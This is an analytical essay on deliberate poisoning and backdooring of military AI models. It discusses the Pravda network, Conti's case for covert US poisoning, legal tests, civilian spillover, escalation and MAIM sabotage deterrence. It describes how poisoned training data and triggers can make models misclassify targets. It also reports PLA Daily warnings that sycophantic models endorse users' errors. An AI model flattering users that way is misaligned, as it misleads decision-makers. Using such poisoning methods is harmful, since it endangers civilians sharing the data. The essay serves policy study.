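The Israeli research institute INSS (2026) classes the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, as a case of state-level poisoning of AI and Wikipedia. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of its tests. A later study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* found Kremlin disinformation in only about 5 percent of answers, and suggested that chatbots cited the network mainly on subjects with few better sources. Both studies tested public chatbots, some of which search the web before answering,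 so neither shows that Russia has changed any model's weights, let alone a military model's.

China's spokespeople are more restrained than its military writers. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that people should stay in charge of military AI and opposed using it to seek "absolute military hegemony", according to Wu (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. A government can sincerely hold that position and still plan to degrade the AI of a country it regards as the hegemon.

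### The case for covert poisoning

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, makes the most direct American argument for poisoning in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). He argues that the United States should corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military models before a war, so that the models misidentify American equipment once fighting starts. This would cost little but force the enemy to spend heavily on finding the damage. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Army's academy at West Point, published the article without endorsing it.

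Conti relies mainly on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers intelligence and national defence. It lets the president approve covert action, meaning activity intended to influence conditions abroad without the United States acknowledging its role. The president must sign a written finding and notify Congress. An intelligence agency would lead, and the Pentagon would provide technical help. Conti compares this with the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, which the military carried out under Title 50 authority.

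Conti also cites a Pentagon intelligence manual, DoDM 5240.01, but concedes that it defines no particular cyber techniques. The manual is weak support because it mainly governs how intelligence staff collect and handle information about Americans. The presidential finding is a much firmer basis. The military may not always need a finding, since a 2018 law classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which is exempt from the covert action rules.

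The practical case is harder to accept. Conti writes that a compromised engineer inside the enemy's programme would have the best chance of success, but also calls this the most difficult and riskiest method. An operation that depends on recruiting such a person is not cheap. Conti sees an opening in the number of Chinese AI researchers who study in the United States, and notes that over 90 percent of those who come for doctorates stay, but those who stay are not working in Chinese military laboratories.

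Conti claims only that poisoning "may statistically increase the likelihood" of errors, especially alongside camouflage and decoys. Conti also warns that adversaries are developing the same methods and that the United States is particularly vulnerable to them, because its military and related programmes use open, commercial and foreign data. An American operation would make it harder for Washington to object when somebody else did the same, though it would not create the danger.

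### Whether corrupted data counts as an attack

In an armed conflict, the strictest rules protecting civilians apply to "attacks", which a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines as acts of violence against the adversary. The United States has not joined that treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary international law.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study by international lawyers, treats a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects. Most of its experts count a loss of function as damage if repair requires replacing physical parts. Some also count it if the victim has to reinstall the operating system or particular data. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes further and regards any operation designed to disable a computer as an attack.

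Degradation fits these tests badly because the system still runs. A poisoned model needs retraining but no new parts, so the poisoning would qualify only under the broader views, and might not qualify even then if the model's accuracy fell only from 95 to 85 percent. The Viasat attack comes closer to qualifying, although the company said a reset could have restored the thousands of modems it replaced.

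If poisoning is not legally an attack, the state responsible does not have to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, as it would for a bombing. It still has a weaker duty to take constant care to spare civilians. However, most lawyers count foreseeable indirect harm when deciding whether an operation is an attack, so one meant to make enemy missiles land in a town would be an attack even if it altered only a file.

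### When a misled weapon hits civilians

Distinction means directing attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. As a matter of policy, Conti would apply both principles to covert poisoning even in peacetime. The attacker would poison only military models and design the trigger to work only in defined military situations.

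An invented example shows why the design matters. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road, 950 of them civilian and 50 military, and a model gets 1 percent of each group wrong. Poisoning raises its error rate to 3 percent for every vehicle:

additional military vehicles missed: 50 × 0.02 = 1

additional civilian vehicles flagged as military: 950 × 0.02 = 19

General degradation would hide one more military vehicle and put 19 more civilian vehicles at risk. If it worked exactly as planned, a backdoor that only made marked launchers look like lorries would not cause any more civilian vehicles to be flagged.

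The army that fires the weapon still has a duty to verify targets, even if an adversary has poisoned the model, and a commander who knows that the model is unreliable cannot put all the blame on the poisoner. But the poisoner may share responsibility for harm it could foresee. Conti also expects a propaganda problem, since an enemy whose weapon killed civilians could blame American interference if it found any sign of tampering.

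The label the attacker chooses also matters legally. The law permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information, but it prohibits killing or capturing an enemy by pretending to have protected status, such as that of medical staff. Making a launcher look like an army lorry is probably a lawful ruse. Making it look like an ambulance carries much more legal risk, though lawyers have not settled whether fooling a model counts as winning an enemy's confidence. It could also endanger real ambulances, because an enemy who discovered the trick would have less reason to trust that label.

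### Sabotage in peacetime

Before a war, two other rules matter most. States may not use force against each other except in self-defence, with the target's consent or with UN Security Council approval. They also may not use coercion to intervene in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself.

Gary Corn and Eric Jensen apply these rules to Chinese AI research in a summary of their chapter for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They think data poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force. Many lawyers argue that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, but no state had said so when Corn and Jensen wrote. China's research isn't an armed attack, so the United States could not justify sabotaging it as self-defence.

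According to Corn and Jensen, whether data poisoning is unlawful intervention depends on its purpose. It might be coercion if the United States corrupted data to force China to change a policy, but might not be if the United States only wanted to slow a project down. They conclude that international law does not rule out carefully designed sabotage, although they say they are not advocating it.

That distinction is weak, because a state whose model no longer works has lost part of its choice about how to defend itself. Many governments, including France's, also hold that some cyber operations violate sovereignty even without coercion. Britain has denied that international law contains such a separate rule. Under the French view, an agent who altered files in a Chinese laboratory could break international law even if the operation passed Corn and Jensen's tests.

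### Data that civilians also use

Bresnick and Probasco warn that because AI relies on large amounts of data, militaries might corrupt that data as a strategy, with potentially profound effects on civilian users. Armies and civilians use many of the same maps, satellite images, weather records and shipping positions. If an enemy moved a bridge in a public map to confuse a military route planner, ambulance drivers could get the same wrong directions. GPS interference has already disrupted civilian travel, leading Finnair in April 2024 to suspend flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month.

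Lawyers disagree about whether data is legally an "object". Most of the Tallinn experts said it was not, so the ban on attacking civilian objects would not protect a civilian database as such. The ICRC counters that deleting or altering essential civilian data can do more harm than destroying a building. Treating data as an object would protect hospital records but not fully protect a map shared by an army and ambulance crews. A civilian object can become a lawful target if an army's use of it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it offers a definite military advantage. The attacker would then have to take into account the expected harm to ambulance patients and other civilians who rely on the map.

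Poisoning large public collections of text raises a further problem because developers in every country use them. Poisoned text that an American agency planted to degrade a Chinese model could also affect Claude or the next model that the Pentagon buys. US law forbids covert action intended to influence American public opinion or politics, but that ban does not clearly cover accidental effects on American software.

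Compton (2026) argues in *Emerging Warfare Dynamics in the Algorithmic Age* that AI is shifting targeting from tanks and aircraft towards critical points across whole societies. Shared data, such as the datasets that hospitals and air traffic controllers need, would be an obvious example. A government could reduce the danger by keeping separate, verified copies, though somebody would have to keep them up to date.

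### How a fault could widen a war

The effects of poisoning an enemy's model are harder to predict than those of bombing a radar, because the attacker may not know which version the enemy is using, what other software corrects its errors or how a commander will act on a wrong output. An operation meant to hide aircraft could also make the model detect aircraft that don't exist. If that model supplies a missile-warning system, the false detection could be far more dangerous than the hidden aircraft.

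The defender has the opposite problem, because ordinary faults can look like sabotage. Suppose, as an invented example, that an army has 20 serious unexplained AI failures in a normal year, one of which is an attack. The chance that any given failure is an attack is 5 percent. In a crisis, commanders assume that attacks have become ten times as common, while the 19 ordinary faults continue:

10 ÷ (10 + 19) ≈ 0.34, or 34 percent

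The same fault now looks almost seven times as suspicious, although nobody has learned anything new about it. Investigators may need weeks to find the cause, and longer to find who was responsible. An expert quoted by Guo (2026), also in Global Times, described how someone in one country could use servers in a second to poison models in a third. Asking a language model for a quick opinion could make things worse, because it might present a commander's existing suspicion of an attack as analysis. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that PLA Daily has warned that models may endorse obvious errors to suit a user's preferences.

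Doubt can also restrain people. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the new system and correctly reported a false alarm. Conti expects doubt about AI to make an enemy hesitate and return to slower human decisions.

Commanders who expect their systems to get worse have a reason to act while those systems still work. A May 2020 PLA Daily article warned of a related pressure, saying that AI leaves an opponent less time to decide, which makes striking first more tempting and threatens strategic stability. It also called algorithms fragile when fed "poisonous data". Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation in PLA publications from 2024 and 2025, so Chinese military writers may have paid less attention to the risk of escalation as their interest in AI grew.

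Whether a commander investigates a strange warning or acts on it immediately probably depends on what would be lost by waiting. A country with missile submarines that can survive a first strike has time to investigate, but a force that fears losing its launchers within ten minutes may not. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That rules out a machine launching by itself, but the person deciding could still be acting on corrupted information.

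The need for secrecy also weakens Conti's argument. Poisoning does its direct damage while the enemy still trusts the model, but the enemy hesitates only once it suspects the model. A state that wanted to cause hesitation could announce that it had poisoned something, whether or not it had, but it would then have little control over how a frightened opponent reacted.

### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of such sabotage to keep the peace. They argued that if a state tried to build AI far more capable than any human and use it to dominate others, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than accept that outcome, and that the expectation of sabotage would discourage the attempt. They called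 this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They described steps of increasing severity. A rival might begin with spying, then covertly degrade training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on power supplies or data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. To keep the situation stable, they recommended that states explain the steps in advance, build large data centres away from cities and accept some inspection of each other's projects.

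Critics doubt that states could see a rival's AI progress clearly enough to know when to sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that outsiders may miss important progress, or imagine progress that has not happened. Satellite pictures can show a large data centre, but not a better training method. Suppose a state puts its loss at 100 if the rival succeeds, and at 20 if the rival retaliates for sabotage. If sabotage would certainly work, it has the lower expected loss whenever the rival's chance of success is above 20 percent. Two analysts with the same satellite pictures could easily estimate that chance at 15 and 25 percent, and so give opposite advice.

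Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not require perfect observation. Large projects employ many people and depend on networks that spies can enter, so a state that cannot be sure of hiding its project has reason to be careful. This argument is plausible for a project with thousands of staff, but less so for a small group with an unexpected idea.

Another weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, perhaps on disputed evidence, against research that is not itself an armed attack. On Corn and Jensen's reasoning, a covert operation might be lawful, but self-defence would not justify bombing a data centre. Supporters of MAIM answer that states would attempt sabotage anyway if they felt threatened enough, so agreed limits are safer than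 improvisation.

Sabotage might not stop an enemy's AI project. The project's owner could restore an earlier copy of the model, move the work to hidden sites or retaliate against the saboteur's data centres. Repeated delays might be enough if the aim were to buy time for negotiation. But covert degradation, a relatively mild form of sabotage, is a poor way to send a warning. It deters nobody if the victim mistakes it for a software bug, and a saboteur who claims responsibility reveals an access route that the victim can close.
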